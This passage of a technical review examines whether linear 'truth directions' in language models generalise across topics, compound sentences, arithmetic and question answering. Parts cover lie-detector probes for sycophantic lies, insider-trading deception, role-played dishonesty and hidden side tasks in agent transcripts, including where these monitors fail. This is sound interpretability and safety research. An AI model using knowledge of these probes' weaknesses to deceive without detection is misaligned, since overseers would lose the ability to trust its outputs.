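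The first half of this result is not very surprising. The pooled directions t_G and t_P describe an average over topics, so any topic-specific part of the mean difference for cities that lies outside their plane is enough to keep the city statements separable. The failure on other topics is more informative because it means that most of what the two directions missed was not shared across topics. Bürger and colleagues took this as a reason to include equal numbers of statements from each topic, so that no single topic's features dominate the estimate of t_G.

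However, adding conjunctions to the training data restored transfer to conjunctions and disjunctions on other topics, so the leftover was not purely topic-specific. It seems to include some structure that compound sentences share. This shared structure made little difference to accuracy, since directions learned from affirmative and negated statements already worked on compound sentences before the removal.

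Ying and colleagues used a similar procedure, which they call Stratified INLP, to look for general and specific directions in the same model. Their domains were the five kinds of true and false statements, sycophantic lies, three existing honesty tests, and a set where the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counts as a lie.

1. Train a logistic regression probe on all the domains together.
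2. Project every activation onto the probe's nullspace, and train a new probe on the result.
3. Repeat until there are five general directions, each perpendicular to the others.
4. Do the same for smaller groups of domains that still share information, such as definitions, empirical facts and fiction.
5. With all these directions removed, run INLP on each domain alone to get four specific directions per domain.

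The accuracy of the first general direction ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the later general directions were also accurate across domains. Most of the specific directions were accurate on their own domain and near chance on the others.

The number of directions is less meaningful than their existence. INLP can take several rounds to remove what the difference of means would remove in one, so five general directions need not mean that the model has five general representations of truth. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is not ideal for erasure and say they chose it because it yields several accurate, mutually perpendicular directions. Their counts for the intermediate groups are inconsistent, and the total removed before the last step ranges from 14 to 22 across different parts of the paper. This number could affect how specific the remaining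 directions look, because any shared information that the earlier steps miss would remain in the last step.

In their other experiment, they used LEACE to erase the information that separates true from false in one of the five kinds of statement, then trained new probes on every kind. The AUROC on the erased kind fell to about 0.5, while probes for the other kinds still worked almost perfectly on their own data. Transfer between those other kinds became uneven. A probe could still work well on some of them and fail completely on others, depending on both the kind erased and the kind used for training.

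Ying and colleagues take this as evidence for directions that some domains share and others don't. They fitted a model in which every group of domains can have its own shared subspace, with a penalty that favours few subspaces. The fitted model gave the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains, rather than to a single general subspace or to subspaces specific to one domain.

Under that model, erasing one kind of statement deletes every subspace it shares with others. But for a two-valued label, LEACE deletes only one direction, the difference between the class means. Suppose the shared component is s = (1, 0) and the erased domain's own component is u = (0, 1). An orthogonal projection along s + u = (1, 1) turns s into (0.5, −0.5), so about 70% of its length remains (LEACE's oblique projection would leave a different amount). A general direction can therefore remain in weakened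 form, and transfer may then fail first for the domains whose own components are largest. The uneven failures show that the domains don't all rely on one common direction to the same degree, but the exact division into overlapping subspaces depends on the assumptions of the fit.

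## How much does training on varied data help?

Training on varied data helps a lot when the added data breaks a link between truth and a confound, and much less when it repeats that link in a new topic. Unlike projection, it doesn't require the researcher to label the confound in every example. But a probe that works on all its training domains may still fail on a new one, so researchers must measure the benefit on domains left out of training.

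### More examples, more contexts and opposite contexts

Adding more examples or contexts can't remove a confound that is correlated with truth in the same way in every context. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, where truth contributes (1, 0) and the confound (0, 2), the difference of means points along (1, 2) with either one training dataset or forty. If a forty-first dataset reverses the confound and all datasets count equally, the direction moves only to about (1, 1.9). One ordinary dataset and one reversed dataset, weighted equally, give exactly (1, 0).

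Marks and Tegmark trained probes on sentences about cities with and without their negations, and on "x is larger than y" with and without "x is smaller than y". In both cases, the added sentences raised the average accuracy on datasets not used for training. For the cities, most of the gain came on negated statements about Spanish translations, so the probe may only have learned to handle the word "not". The result for numbers is more interesting because the sentences about smaller numbers helped even though they look nothing like the test sets.

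The composition of the training data can matter far more than its size. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests linear probes from earlier work, which differ mainly in their training data, on datasets where truth and a confound have opposite signs. In one dataset, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it, so a probe that tracks obedience has an AUROC below 0.5. On Llama-3.3-70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the exception had an inverted sign and scored 0 on another test. The probe with the largest training set, 129,776 responses, scored 0.032.

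They then trained a new probe on three simple topics in three equally weighted formats: affirmative statements, negated statements, and yes-no questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For these questions, the false answer follows the instruction, and the model gave it over 99% of the probability it assigned to the two answers. The new probe scored 1.000 on the formatting test, compared with 0.105 for a probe trained on similar data without these questions.

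That perfect score is unsurprising because the training data reversed the same confound. The new probe also did better on false claims by characters such as a flat-earther (0.976 against 0.885), which is a fairer test because the training data had no such characters. However, on Gemma 4 one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on all three confound tests but only 0.171 on the characters' claims, so other confounds must remain.

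Obedience agrees with truth in two of the three formats and opposes it in the third, so a difference of means would keep about a third of the obedience component (2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3). Logistic regression, which von Klinski and colleagues used, can drop the component entirely once the data contain counterexamples.

No amount of training data helps separate two concepts if their labels always match in that data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires always match, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either. Conversations with rivals are counterexamples because the two labels are opposites.

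Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward to play the game. At the model's final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of variety. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Ambiguous training data therefore doesn't always produce the wrong probe, but a researcher can't tell from that data whether it has.

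### Training on more than forty datasets

Researchers often don't know which confound to reverse, but they can train on many different datasets and hope that the confound doesn't hold in some of them. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained on up to 800 examples from each of 41 datasets covering 14 tasks. They tested on eight datasets covering three other tasks: short-answer questions, sentence completion and summarisation.

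The first probes were trained on TruthfulQA alone. Logistic regression was 82.3% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but only 54.4% accurate on the eight test datasets, where guessing gives 50%. The accuracy of the difference-of-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%.

They then compared three kinds of training set. The cross-task probe trains only on the 14 other tasks. The cross-domain probe adds the remaining datasets from the test dataset's own task, and the in-domain probe also adds training examples from the test dataset itself. For one baseline, they asked the model whether an answer is correct, and for the other, they used the probability the model gives to the answer. They also fine-tuned the whole model to judge truth, which gives a rough upper limit. The table gives average accuracy for Llama-2-7B-chat.

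| Method | Cross-task | Cross-domain | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 69.2% | 71.4% | 79.1% |
| Difference-of-means probe | 70.5% | 69.5% | 71.6% |
| Asking the model | 64.8% | 66.1% | 68.7% |
| Answer probability | 60.9% | 62.6% | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 77.7% | 76.1% | 85.2% |

Training on varied data raised accuracy on unseen tasks by 15 to 20 points compared with training on TruthfulQA alone. In-domain logistic regression was still well ahead of the cross-task probes, so roughly ten points of its accuracy depend on the particular dataset. The cross-task probes' lead over the baselines varied by model. In Mistral-7B, the difference of means reached 77.1% against 64.3% for the better baseline, but in Llama-2-13B-chat it was only 1.2 points ahead of asking the model.

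Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks. Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800, so around 400 varied examples matched more than 30,000. Fine-tuning gained more from the added tasks than the probes did, going from less accurate than the probes with one training task to much more accurate with many.

The held-out tasks may share a confound with the training tasks. Where a dataset had no false answers, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 usually wrote them, while the true answers came from the dataset. This was the case for TriviaQA, one of the test datasets, so a probe that detected text written by GPT-4 would transfer to it. The confound cannot explain all of the transfer, because Story Cloze comes with its own wrong endings, and the difference of means still scored 73% there, compared with 66% for asking the model.

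More examples do help in some settings. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 families and trained probes on increasing numbers of examples, always drawn equally from all the families. With more examples, the probes kept getting better at detecting hidden side tasks in a separate set of agent tests. The probes include a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens and probably needs more data than a linear probe. Examples within a family also vary more than repeated draws from a fixed template would, so some of the gain may come from variety.

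### Which datasets transfer best?

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a LessWrong post by mishajw, compared single training sets by training about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, one for each combination of eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. It scored each probe by "recovered accuracy", which is the probe's accuracy on another dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset.

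From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best probe, a difference of means trained on questions about the topics of encyclopaedia entries, recovered 92.8% on average. Linear discriminant analysis did better than the difference of means on its training dataset but transferred worse than every other method, as expected from the filter account in the section on estimators.

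Recovered accuracy can make a weak probe look better than it is. If the best direct probe on a two-choice dataset is 62% accurate, random guessing recovers 81% of that accuracy. One reader raised a similar concern, and mishajw replied that the best direct probes' accuracies looked sensible, but the post doesn't list them.

The datasets came from three sources, and transfer was better within a source than between sources. Eight question sets from Burns and colleagues transferred best on average, ahead of five multiple-choice sets and five sets of simple statements from Marks and Tegmark. The best single dataset, though, consisted of statements that join two city facts with "and". The averages also favour the largest group, because seven of the other 17 datasets come from the same source for a probe trained on one of the eight question sets, compared with four for a probe trained on simple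 statements.

Other evidence favours training on simple, curated statements. Bao and colleagues trained probes on 70% of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested them on the rest. These probes generally had a lower AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on simple factual statements. One likely reason is that Llama-3.1-8B can't answer many of the questions correctly, so the labels don't match what the model represents as true. Simple, uncontroversial statements avoid this mismatch.

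Uncurated data can also contain shortcuts. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a classifier that used only six surface features of the wording labelled 68.9% of TruthfulQA's answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. Without the features related to negation, the AUROC fell to 0.592. A probe trained on TruthfulQA could therefore learn a good deal from wording alone, which may partly explain why such probes transferred so poorly in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

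### Does success on every domain prove a shared direction?

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all ten of their domains. On each domain, it did about as well as the best probe trained on a single domain. This held even for flattery and inverted expectations, where probes trained on the other kinds of statement fail. They conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one domain at a time doesn't find them.

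The conclusion doesn't follow from this result alone. Suppose that there is no shared component and that each of n domains has its own truth axis aₖ. All the axes have length 1 and are perpendicular. A statement in domain k with label y = ±1 has the activation y aₖ plus noise. On balanced, pooled data, the difference of means then points along

w = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

Since aₖ is perpendicular to every term of this sum except itself, w·aₖ = 1. A statement in any training domain therefore scores y plus noise, and without noise the probe classifies all n domains perfectly. In a new domain, w·aₙ₊₁ = 0, so the score is unrelated to truth and the AUROC is 0.5. Ying and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which cannot reveal this failure because it holds out examples but keeps every domain in the training data.

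In the training domains, the only sign of the problem is noise. The score adds up the noise along n axes, so its noise grows as √n while the signal stays at 1. The table compares this model with one in which each domain's truth direction has length 1 and consists of a shared part of length 0.3 and a perpendicular part of its own. The noise has standard deviation 0.2 in every direction, and the entries are AUROCs calculated from the two models.

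| Training domains | No shared part: training domains | No shared part: new domain | Small shared part: training domains | Small shared part: new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With ten domains, the two models differ by 0.01 on the training domains and by 0.43 on a new one. The last column also shows that variety helps, because each added domain makes the shared part a larger share of the sum. A shared component too weak for good transfer between two domains can therefore work well after training on ten.

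Ying and colleagues' data probably fall between these two models. Probes transfer among their five kinds of statement, so those domains share something. But the joint probe might combine that shared direction with separate directions for flattery and inverted expectations. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that a general direction may be a superposition of domain-specific ones. Training on nine domains and testing on the tenth would help settle the question.

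### Leaving whole domains out

Several other studies tested on whole domains left out of training. Bürger and colleagues left out each topic in turn, Liu and colleagues left out three tasks, and Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on agent tasks outside their 28 families. Liu and colleagues found a cross-task accuracy of about 70%, which should have been close to 50% without a shared component. This is therefore better evidence for a shared component than the near-perfect joint scores of Ying and colleagues.

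Held-out data still has to differ from the training data in the right way. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained to detect lies about one subject (geography, science or history) transferred to the other two with an AUC of 1.000. But all the lies used the same template, so the probes could have detected the template instead. A stricter test would use lies in a format that wasn't in the training data.

A leave-one-domain-out test can avoid most of these problems if the researcher follows these steps.

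1. Group the datasets into domains by topic, sentence form, prompt and source. Put datasets that share a template or a method of generating false answers in the same domain.
2. Leave one domain out and train on the others. Use only the others to choose the layer, the penalty and the threshold as well.
3. Test on the domain left out, then repeat for each domain.
4. Compare each score with that of a probe trained on the domain itself, and with that of a classifier that uses only the wording.
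5. Report the lowest score as well as the average, since a good average can hide a domain where the probe is reversed.

The training set needs equal numbers of true and false examples in each domain, and roughly equal weight for each domain whatever its size. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced the labels exactly, capped each family at 8,000 rows, and controlled for transcript length and number of messages. Both halves of a contrast pair also need to be on the same side of the train/test split, as they are in *Judging by the Cover*, because otherwise the probe is trained on half of each test question.

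Crossing the label with likely confounds takes more planning. In most of their families, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to a conversation and supply the answer "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, and the reverse holds for "No". The label therefore depends on whether the reply correctly describes the earlier answer, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting only the word "Yes" or only the earlier lie.

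With a difference of means, contexts that reverse a confound need as much weight as contexts that don't, but with logistic regression they can have less.

In a comment on mishajw's post, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* noted that, in Llama-2-13B, adding negated statements to the training data helped with other negated statements but usually made transfer to affirmative ones slightly worse. The two-direction model predicts this, because a probe trained on a balanced mix of both does not use t_P.

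## Do truth directions hold for compound and multi-step statements?

Truth directions learned from single facts carry over to sentences that join two facts, but they are considerably less accurate there. They mostly fail on sentences that require counting or several steps of arithmetic. Sometimes the truth value lies along a different direction, and sometimes the model does not seem to have computed it by the end of the sentence.

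### Joining two facts with "and" or "or"

Judging "It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Jilin is in Japan" takes more steps than judging a single fact. According to Bao and colleagues, the model must determine whether each part is true, interpret the word that joins them, and apply the rule for that word. The result must also reach the final token by the layer the probe reads.

Bürger and colleagues tested conjunctions ("and") and disjunctions ("or") on each of their six topics. They took the conjunctions about cities from Marks and Tegmark and built those for the other five topics themselves. Each part of a conjunction is true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, independently of the other, so about half of the conjunctions are true. Most of the disjunctions give two alternatives for one subject, such as two countries for one city, and at most one is right.

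They trained their probes only on affirmative and negated statements. The first version of their paper gives these accuracies, averaged over conjunctions and disjunctions.

| Method | Accuracy on compound statements |
|---|---|
| TTPD | 75.1 ± 0.4% |
| Logistic regression | 70.2 ± 1.6% |
| CCS | 69.7 ± 3.6% |

TTPD was about 94% accurate on single facts about unseen topics, so its accuracy dropped almost 20 percentage points when two facts were joined. Translating the single facts into German lowered accuracy by only a few points, so an unfamiliar form alone does not explain the larger drop.

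Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a probe can misjudge either part of a compound sentence. But a probe that judged each part correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, and combined the two judgements perfectly would still label about 92% of the conjunctions correctly. *CCS on compound sentences*, an online post that tests Llama models with 70 billion parameters, sets a stricter standard, under which accuracy should not fall at all because a model that is equally certain of two simple answers should be just as certain of the answer that joins them.

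A probe could reach about 75% even if the activations contained no combined truth value. For example, the final token might hold only the sum of the two parts' truth values, with +1 for a true part and −1 for a false one.

| Parts | Sum | "Both X and Y" | "Either X or Y" | Share of the conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | +2 | True | True | 50% |
| One true | 0 | False | True | 41% |
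| Neither true | −2 | False | False | 9% |

A probe with its threshold at zero labels the first and last rows correctly and is at chance on the middle one. Its accuracy is 79% on the conjunctions and 75% on disjunctions with at most one correct alternative. The AUROC would be perfect for both, because the sum ranks every true conjunction above every false one, and likewise for disjunctions. Classifying them correctly only requires raising the threshold for "and" and lowering it for "or".

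A high AUROC on compound sentences is weak evidence that the model has combined the parts into one truth value, because a probe could score well by reading only the sum of the parts' truth signals. A better test would join the same true part and false part with "and" and then with "or". This changes the truth value but not the sum, so a probe that reads only the sum would give both sentences the same score. Neither Bürger and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues report this comparison.

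Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on all the single statements and tested them on the same compound sentences, using Llama-3.1-8B. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic, for both conjunctions and disjunctions. The probes transferred notably better to conjunctions than to disjunctions on three topics: animal classes, element symbols and Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions may be harder for the model to interpret.

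Sentence construction could also contribute. A true disjunction on these topics always contains a false alternative, unlike a true conjunction, so its words fit together less well. But the disjunctions about cities and inventors are built the same way, and Bao and colleagues report no such gap there, so sentence construction cannot be the whole explanation.

Conjunctions about cities were also the best single training set in *How well do truth probes generalise?*. This result surprised a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, who had no great explanation but suggested that conjunctions might help a probe find truth rather than just "correct statement of factual recall".

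### Counting cities and checking equations

Poulis and colleagues tested how much a task can require beyond plain recall before the truth direction stops working. They built nine tasks, with each level of difficulty adding something to work out.

| Task | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | "The city of Paris is in France." |
| F1 | Recall one fact and negate it | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
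| F2 | Recall two facts and join them with "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | Count over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." |
| F4 | Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany |
| F5 | Keep two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of the six are in Germany and 1 is in Greece |
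| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

All the F tasks are about the locations of cities, so the harder ones need no extra knowledge. In the false equations, the stated result is off by 1 to 10, so the error isn't obvious. Poulis and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the final token for each task, at every layer of four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

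Starting in the early to middle layers, probes for F0 to F3 were almost perfect on held-out sentences from their own task. Probes could detect truth in arithmetic and the harder counting tasks only at much later layers. At layer 12, a probe trained on one-operation equations scored only about 0.65 on held-out one-operation equations. The layer that Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues chose for models of this size therefore works for city facts but is too early for arithmetic.

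Even at its best layer, the F4 probe reached only about 0.8. To find out why, Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list. The score dropped when the list grew from two cities to three, but hardly fell further with four or five. They conclude that the difficulty comes from counting, and that the model solves F3 without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the country.

In transfer tests at layer 25, the F0 probe worked well on F1, F2 and F3 but poorly on F4 and F5. Training on a harder task didn't help much. The F3 probe scored 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4. In arithmetic, the A1 probe did worse on A2 than on A1 and worse still on A3, and the A2 probe scored below 0.65 on A3.

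The sum from the previous table may explain why three cities make such a difference. "Exactly two of these two cities are in France" is true only when both cities match, so a probe can get the answer from a threshold on the number of matches. "Exactly two of these three" is false with one match and also with three. No threshold separates two from both one and three, so a linear probe can succeed only if the model has already compared the count with the stated number.

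The equations have the same structure, because a stated result can be too high or too low. Poulis and colleagues did not test this explanation, but sentences such as "At least two of the following cities are in Germany" would make it easy to check. Having more German cities in the list never makes such a sentence false, so a direction that adds up the parts should work even with five cities.

### Has the model computed the answer?

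A probe can fail on a harder task because the model has not computed the truth value by the final token, so there is no direction to find. It can also fail because the model represents the truth value along a different direction. Training a new probe on the harder task helps distinguish these cases. If the new probe also fails, the model probably hasn't computed the truth value by that token. If it succeeds where the old one failed, the direction has changed.

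The model can make errors on the new task while the truth direction also changes. Suppose the model reaches the right verdict on a share r of the statements and the opposite verdict on the rest, and a new probe reads its verdict perfectly. That probe has an AUROC of r against the correct labels. If the direction were the same in both tasks, the old probe would also score r. The gap between r and 1 therefore measures the model's errors, and the gap between the old and new probes' scores measures how much the direction has changed.

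| Training task | Test task | Transferred probe | Probe trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | F0 to F2 | 0.96 | Close to 1 |
| F3 | F4 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| A2 | A3 | Below 0.65 | 0.59, when the prompt asks whether the equation is correct |

For F4, the new probe scores 0.18 below perfect, and the transferred probe scores another 0.25 below the new one. Both kinds of failure seem to be present. Poulis and colleagues argue that the failed transfer cannot come from a lack of ability, since truth is linearly readable in F4. Their argument holds for the 0.25 gap but does not explain the 0.18 gap.

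For A3, there is little for any direction to transfer to, so the low score is almost no evidence about whether arithmetic and facts share a truth direction. The first row is much better evidence. A probe trained only on one-operation equations separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly, which is hard to explain unless the two kinds of statement share a component once the model has computed both.

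This diagnosis depends on the new probe being good. The truth direction accounted for 17% of the variance in the activations for F0 and 29% for F2, but only 1.0% for A1 and 0.5% for A3. A direction with a small share of the variance is harder to estimate, though truth can still be readable, since A1 statements separate well at layer 25. The arithmetic tasks also had the least training data, with 700 equations for activations of 4,096 numbers, compared with 1,400 sentences for each counting task. Some of A3's poor score may therefore reflect a weak probe. Training on several thousand more equations would show how much.

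A low probe score also doesn't prove the model lacks the answer. Poulis and colleagues read only the final token with a linear probe, and they acknowledge that truth could be spread over other tokens or stored in a non-linear form. They didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers either. If the model judged A3 equations correctly when asked, the answer would have to be in a place or form that the probe missed. If it guessed, it probably never computed the answer.

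Length is another possible cause, because the harder sentences are also longer. The list experiment suggests that length matters little for counting, since results were hardly worse for sentences with five cities than for sentences with three. There is no similar control for the equations.

### Larger models and reasoning models

The difficulty with counting appeared in all four models, and transfer to F3 was also poor in the other three. Instructing the models to judge correctness improved transfer from some tasks to the simple facts, but not to the harder counting tasks. All four models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the failure that starts at three cities may well start at a higher number in larger models.

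Some evidence on compound structure comes from larger models. Bürger and colleagues found their two truth directions in Gemma-2-27B as well, and Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well to and from logical statements in Llama-3.3-70B. Bao and colleagues tested their 70-billion-parameter models only on negation. None of these experiments tested counting over long lists or multi-step arithmetic, so they cannot show whether the F4 and A3 failures shrink with size. A larger model should be able to do more steps before the end of a sentence, which would help with failures caused by missing computation, but its directions for counting and recall would not necessarily be closer together.

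These studies probe the activation at the end of the equation, but reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model might solve every A3 equation in those steps even though its activations at that point don't yet encode whether the equation is correct. A fair test would probe the activation after the steps and check whether the direction learned from plain facts about cities still separates correct equations from incorrect ones.

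## Do truth directions carry over to questions and answers?

Probes trained on simple statements can usually tell correct answers to questions from incorrect ones better than chance. Probes trained to detect a model's own mistakes rarely work on other tasks unless those tasks need similar skills. These results conflict less than they seem to, because detecting whether a statement the model reads is true differs from detecting whether an answer it writes is correct.

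### Reading a statement and writing an answer

The statement "The city of Paris is in Japan" is false regardless of the model. For written answers, the model answers a question and the researcher marks the answer right or wrong against a reference. Another model would make different mistakes, so the labels depend on the model. The wrong answers are also an unrepresentative sample of falsehoods, because a model that has learned the right answer will usually give it, so many of its wrong answers come from questions it couldn't answer. A probe trained on them may learn to detect that the model lacks the answer instead of detecting falsehood.

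In a made-up example, a model is certain of the right answer to half of a set of two-choice questions and can only guess at the rest. A researcher can show it both choices, one right and one wrong, or let it write its own answer. The table gives the AUROC of two signals. The first is the model's belief that a given answer is right (1 or 0 when it is certain, 0.5 when it is guessing). The second is whether the model knows the answer to the question, which is the same for both choices.

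| Signal | Offered answers | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in this answer | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Whether the model knows the answer to the question | 0.50 | 0.83 |

A probe trained on written answers could learn either signal, because the two do equally well there. If it learns the second, it is useless on offered answers. Balanced sets of statements work like offered answers, because they contain true and false claims about the same kinds of subject.

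Models seem to have something like the second signal. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the last token of a question, before the model had written anything that could be true or false. They computed a direction by taking the difference between the mean activations for questions that the model went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The direction came from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, but it also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals and simple sums. It predicted success better than the models' stated confidence or classifiers that used only the question's text. The direction's score also correlated strongly with whether a model answered "I don't know" without being told that it could.

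The same direction was close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that correctness in factual recall and in mathematical reasoning may lie along different directions. Alternatively, the model's activations may not yet indicate whether it will succeed, because it hasn't started on the problem by the end of the question. The success on simple sums fits the second explanation a little better.

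Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separates correctness from the model's own judgement of its answer. The two usually agree, so Lu built cases where they conflict. In these cases, directions fitted to correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model confidently endorsed above right answers that it confidently rejected. A direction can therefore transfer between tasks because it tracks self-judgement in all of them, so good transfer doesn't prove that it tracks correctness.

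### From statements to answers

Bao and colleagues tested whether a truth direction depends on a text's meaning rather than its form. They tested the same four kinds of probe they had used on compound sentences, again trained on single-fact statements, on question-answer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. For MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark, they took 50 questions from each of 57 subjects and paired each question with its right answer and one wrong answer. For TriviaQA, they sampled 20 answers to each question from the model. They also used two sets of questions about a passage (SciQ and BoolQ) and a set of true and false summaries of articles (XSum).

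They report that the probes transferred to all of these. Adding worked examples to the prompt or listing the possible answers generally made the probes more accurate. On MMLU, five examples helped almost exactly as much when three had wrong answers as when all five were correct. The probes therefore seem to respond to the final answer, with the earlier ones serving as context.

As a practical test, Bao and colleagues kept only the TriviaQA answers that the probe labelled as true. This raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1% and kept 80.3% of the answers. These figures imply that the probe kept about 93% of the right answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones.

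Bao and colleagues compare these probes with chance, as they did for negated statements. The filtering result gives a better idea of how well the probes transfer. A classifier that only keeps or discards answers at these rates has an AUROC of about (1 + 0.93 − 0.65)/2 = 0.64. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, the same rates would imply an AUROC of about 0.78. That is well above chance, but far below the near-perfect separation of simple true and false statements.

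Even this may overstate how well the probe recognises truth on TriviaQA. Bao and colleagues pooled the answers to all the questions, so a probe could raise accuracy by discarding every answer to the hard questions. That wouldn't work on MMLU, where each question contributes one right answer and one wrong one, so the MMLU result is better evidence that a direction learned from statements carries over to answers.

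### Detecting a model's own mistakes

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters freely answer questions from ten datasets, then trained a linear probe on each dataset to separate right answers from wrong ones. The probes worked best on activations from the part of the answer that determines whether it is correct, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC was 0.85 at that part of the answer and 0.71 at the last token. On maths problems, it was 0.92 and 0.74.

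Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets, scoring it by AUROC or 1 − AUROC, whichever was larger. This score is never below 0.5 and counts a reversed probe as a success. According to *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a test for hallucinated answers, where a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. Orgad and colleagues' measure would turn 0.18 into 0.82, but someone without labels for the new task wouldn't know that the probe was reversed.

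Even with this generous measure, most of the transfer was no better than a baseline that uses the model's output scores for the tokens of its answer. Probes beat the baseline mainly between tasks that need similar skills. One such group was TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and a set of questions about film roles. Another was three common-sense reasoning tasks. The probe trained on TriviaQA also transferred to maths, but the maths probe did not transfer to TriviaQA, and Orgad and colleagues could not explain why. They conclude that models have many skill-specific ways of encoding truthfulness instead of a universal one.

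The baseline comparison shows that the transferred probes add little in practice, but it doesn't show that they use the same information as the baseline. Two signals can be equally accurate but make different errors. Combining the probes with the output scores would test this, since any improvement would have to come from information the scores lack.

Orgad and colleagues also used their probes to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried, with gains of 30 to 40 points in some categories where the model had no stable preference for the right answer. A probe that only recognised hard questions couldn't have produced these gains, because all 30 answers share the same question. However, each probe was trained on the same task it was tested on, so the experiment doesn't show that the signal transfers.

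### Seven tasks compared

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, make the strongest case against transfer. They used three models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, all instruction-tuned) and seven datasets:

- general questions (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA)
- reading comprehension (SQUAD)
- biology questions (BioASQ)
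- maths word problems (SVAMP, which is simple, and GSM8K, which is harder)

The models generated the answers, another language model graded them, and Azizian and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset. Their main results use the last layer of the Qwen model, at the token that ends the answer.

Probes transferred among the three sets of general questions but did much worse on most other pairs of tasks. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had a similarity above 0.7. Pairs with higher cosine similarity tended to transfer better. The correlation was 0.59, so cosine similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in how much performance a probe lost when transferred. Results were similar at other layers and tokens and in the other two models.

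They then trained sparse probes, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. These were about as accurate as the ordinary probes on their own tasks, but most pairs shared less than 15% of their non-zero weights. TriviaQA and Natural Questions were again an exception, sharing more than 30%. A shared truth direction could also produce this low overlap, so it is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it seems. If a hundred numbers in the activation all carry the same truth signal plus some noise, a sparse probe needs only a few of them, and training will select those that happen to be least noisy in its task. Two tasks with identical truth directions could then give probes that don't overlap at all.

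Training a probe on six tasks and testing it on the seventh didn't solve the problem. Azizian and colleagues also looked for the best weighted sum of the six other probes, using labels from the target task to choose the weights, but it still did worse than a probe trained on that task. They also tried a more complex classifier, with 16 small neural networks and a gate that chooses between them. It did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks, even when they tuned its settings on the test task.

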